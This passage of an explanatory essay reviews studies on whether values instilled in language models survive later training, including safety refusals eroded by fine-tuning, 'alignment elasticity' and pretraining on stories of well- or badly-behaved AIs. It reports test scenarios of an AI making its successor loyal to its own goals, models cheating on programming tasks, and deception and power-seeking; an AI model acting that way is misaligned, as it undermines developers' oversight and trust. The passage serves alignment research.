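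The KL rule itself did less well. In the language models Shenfeld and colleagues trained, it explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 in their models, which would explain about 27 per cent. One Qwen model lost fewer points at a higher divergence, 11.9 at 9.2 compared with 14 at 3.0. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why a larger shift on a new task damages old abilities.

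A simulation by Chen and colleagues suggests when reinforcement learning might lose its advantage over supervised training. They represented old knowledge and a new task as two separate humps on a line. When the learner was a single hump that had to move from one to the other, the stand-in for reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than the supervised method. A learner with two humps could move one and leave the other in place, but when the new task was very far away, the stand-in for reinforcement learning damaged the old hump too.

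The comparison with shards is loose, but an agent with separate diamond and maze circuits would resemble the learner with two humps, while one with the "one big circuit" that some people expect would be more like the learner with a single hump. If the comparison holds, the diamond agent might keep its values through tasks that resemble what it already does, and lose them when it has to learn something really new.

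Reinforcement learning finds a nearby solution among those that earn the reward, which helps preserve an old value only if one of those solutions includes it. If the designers reward the agent for finishing mazes quickly, and stopping to look at diamonds wastes time, every good solution involves walking past the diamonds.

These two studies also mostly measure skills. Someone can forget how to solve equations without caring any less about their friends, and can also come to care less about them while still remembering the maths. Chen and colleagues included two sets of safety questions, but averaged the scores with those from the other tests. Their results give some reason to hope that values last, because values and skills are stored in the same weights, but the results don't show separately whether values lasted.

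### When safety training wears off

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied something closer to a value. They used reinforcement learning to teach models to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. The models were Mistral and versions of Qwen 2.5 with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each model on school maths problems, using a range of learning rates and training lengths, and measured both behaviours again.

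Safety and helpfulness both fell as the KL divergence from the earlier model grew. Helpfulness almost collapsed when the divergence reached about 0.3 per token (a piece of a word). Larger models kept more of both behaviours. Another 48 combinations of settings with Mistral gave similar results, including the near-collapse in helpfulness at around 0.3.

The maths problems contained no harmful requests, so nothing in them rewarded harmful answers. In the earlier model's terms, this looks like spillover from one context to another, which is enough to cause value drift even without a rival that earns more reward. But almost all of this later training was supervised, and the two studies above suggest that reinforcement learning would have done less damage.

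The researchers tested only one case of later reinforcement learning, rewarding the models for being helpful. This still weakened safety somewhat, and the versions that gained the most helpfulness lost the most safety. The covariance result would predict this if some helpful answers are also unsafe. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the models cared less about avoiding harm or had only become worse at spotting harmful requests.

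Sabbaghi and colleagues also designed a training method to make early behaviour last. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward. Theirs maximises

−τ · log E[ exp(−r / τ) ]

where τ is a positive number that the designers choose. A small τ makes occasional low rewards count for more. Suppose one model earns 0.8 every time, and another earns 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. The second has the higher average, 0.9 against 0.8. But with τ at 0.2 the first scores 0.8 and the second only about 0.45. The researchers derived this formula by asking for a policy that would still earn a good reward after the worst change within a fixed KL distance.

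Models trained by the two methods both scored 73 per cent in maths. The researchers then fine-tuned them on programming. The ordinary model's maths score fell to 42.3 per cent, while that of the best version of the robust model fell only to 64.5 per cent. Both ended up about equally good at programming, so the robust model did not keep more of its maths by learning less programming.

Two models can therefore behave almost identically now but differ a lot in how well that behaviour survives further training. Lang's equation offers one possible reason. If an agent's score for approaching a diamond is 3 higher than its score for turning away, it approaches 95 per cent of the time. A second agent with a difference of 6 approaches 99.75 per cent of the time, so the two would be hard to tell apart. But if later training reduces the difference by 3 in both agents, the first approaches only half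 the time, while the second still approaches 95 per cent of the time.

Ordinary policy gradients have little effect once an agent nearly always succeeds, so they are slow to build up this kind of margin. With rewards of 0 and 1 and τ at 0.2, the robust method's update is about 12 times as large as the ordinary one when the agent succeeds 99 per cent of the time. This may explain part of the improvement in safety, although it seems less relevant to the maths test, where neither model came close to a perfect score.

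Turner thinks this makes the early stage of the diamond agent's training more important, because watching the agent walk up to diamonds wouldn't show whether its diamond shard was strong enough to survive training in the mazes.

### Whether models spring back

If later training can weaken an early value, then pretraining, which comes first and uses far more data, might have the most durable effect. Ji, Wang and colleagues argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) that models behave a bit like springs, a property they call elasticity. Alignment training moves models away from their pretrained behaviour, and further training lets them return to it.

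Their theory treats a language model as a way of compressing text, since better predictions allow shorter codes. They consider a model that has to compress a large pretraining dataset, a small alignment dataset and a still smaller new one. As the new dataset grows, the model's fit to each of the other two worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If pretraining used a million times as much text as alignment, the fit to the alignment data would worsen about a million times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

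This would be a serious problem for any value that comes from post-training. But the theorem assumes training on all three datasets together, whereas developers usually fine-tune on the new data alone. Lang's argument has the same gap. The theorem also depends on an assumption about how probability is spread over texts, which Ji and colleagues list as its main theoretical limitation.

Their first experiment tested whether models resist moving away from pretraining. They saved three copies of a model during supervised fine-tuning, then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers (forwards) and later copies on earlier copies' answers (backwards). Training loss was always lower going backwards. With Llama 2 and the Alpaca data, for example, the loss was 0.159 going from the second copy back to the first and 0.202 going forwards.

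Some of the other differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. Lower loss also doesn't necessarily mean that the model is reverting to its earlier behaviour. The earlier copy's answers may just have been easier to predict, and the later copy had already been through the training stage that produced them.

In the second experiment, the researchers trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behaviour, either positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on between 100 and 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models with more good training behaved better at first. Once the bad examples started, they got worse faster and ended up behaving worse than models with less good training. This effect grew with model size and the amount of pretraining.

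Turner's account doesn't predict this. More training on good behaviour should strengthen the circuits behind it, and stronger circuits should take longer to undo. Even the simple model of two competing scores can't produce this result, because if two models get the same updates, the one that starts with a larger preference for safe answers would still have the larger preference afterwards.

An elastic pull is one explanation. Another is that training on 10,000 safe answers also taught the model a lot about the kind of questions in the dataset, which could have made unsafe answers to similar questions easier to learn. Testing the model on an unrelated bad behaviour might help distinguish the two explanations.

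The finding about size also seems to conflict with the results of Sabbaghi and colleagues, whose larger models forgot less. The difference may be in the later data. Maths problems don't directly train a model to be unsafe, whereas Ji and colleagues trained their models on unsafe answers, and larger models may learn any training data faster. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adds that individual examples differ in how strongly they push a model back, so the content of later training may matter more than the amount.

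### Stories about well-behaved AIs

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the effect of pretraining more directly. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text, varying only the material about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent artificial documents about AIs facing difficult choices. The AIs in these documents behaved well for one model and badly for the other.

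The researchers then gave the models thousands of short scenarios with two options. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 45 per cent of the time. Removing discussion of AI from that text reduced this to 31 per cent, and adding stories about good AIs reduced it to 9 per cent. Adding stories about bad AIs raised it to 51 per cent.

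The artificial documents covered scenarios like the ones in these questions, so the models might just have remembered the answers. But the researchers had also held out 1,503 questions from other sources and written no documents about them. On those questions, good stories reduced the rate from 40 to 6 per cent, while bad stories had no effect.

All the models then went through the same fairly standard post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on about 2 million conversations followed by DPO. When the prompt also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good stories chose the bad option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. The effect of training on less than 6 billion tokens of stories had survived post-training.

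The persona selection account would predict this, since stories about good AIs make a well-behaved assistant more likely and ordinary conversations do little to change that. The account less easily explains why the model trained on text about bad AIs behaved better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text.

Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may make it easier to train against later. In the terms used for the diamond agent, pretraining would have given the network a recogniser for bad behaviour, and post-training would have changed what the network did with it. This would fit Lang's view of where concepts come from, but the explanation is a guess, and nobody examined these models' internal features to check it.

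The results also don't show that the good behaviour lasted because it was learned early. Some models were trained on the artificial stories only in the last 1 per cent of pretraining. After post-training, they chose the bad option 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for models trained on about ten times as many such stories throughout pretraining. If the first values to form had an advantage, as gradient starvation would suggest, the gap should probably have been larger.

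There are other reasons for caution. The models chose between written options rather than acting on them, and they were too weak for realistic tasks. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of the differences might be chance. Their post-training also included no reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which is now a large part of how developers train leading models. A value that survives training on 270,000 preference pairs might not survive this kind of training.

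### Values that depend on the context

If values are active only in some contexts, safety training could change a model's behaviour in one kind of task but not in others. Suppose a model learns to cheat on programming tasks that take many steps and use software tools, and its developers then train it to behave well in ordinary conversation. If the cheating comes from a shard that activates only in programming tasks, training on conversations produces no gradient for that shard, and the model could behave well in conversation but still cheat when programming.

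The experiments with insecure code showed that bad behaviour can spread from one task to others. Tice and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that this also happens in realistic post-training. Tice and colleagues tried to prevent it by pretraining models on stories about good AIs. The effects of this pretraining had survived training on ordinary conversations, but they didn't stop bad behaviour from spreading when later training pushed the models towards it.

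Their main experiment also offers weak evidence about context. The safety examples in post-training dealt mostly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test questions dealt with deception and seeking power. The model trained on good stories got slightly worse on these questions after post-training, which the researchers attribute to this mismatch. Learning to refuse dangerous requests apparently didn't make it more honest with its developers.

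A context-dependent shard would produce this, but so would many other things. Any learner generalises imperfectly when its training examples don't cover the test cases. A single character could also behave differently in different situations, like someone who is generous with friends and ruthless at work. Such a division can be sharp. In the experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, whether the model answered or refused a question depended only on a label.

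To support the shard explanation, researchers would have to look inside the network. In Lang's equation, safety training in conversation would lower the bad shard's activation strength during conversations but leave its bid intact. Turning the shard back on during a conversation should then restore the bad behaviour, much as Lee and colleagues brought back toxic text by strengthening the triggers of a few units. If it didn't, the training had changed the bid itself, and any bad behaviour left in programming tasks would need a different explanation.
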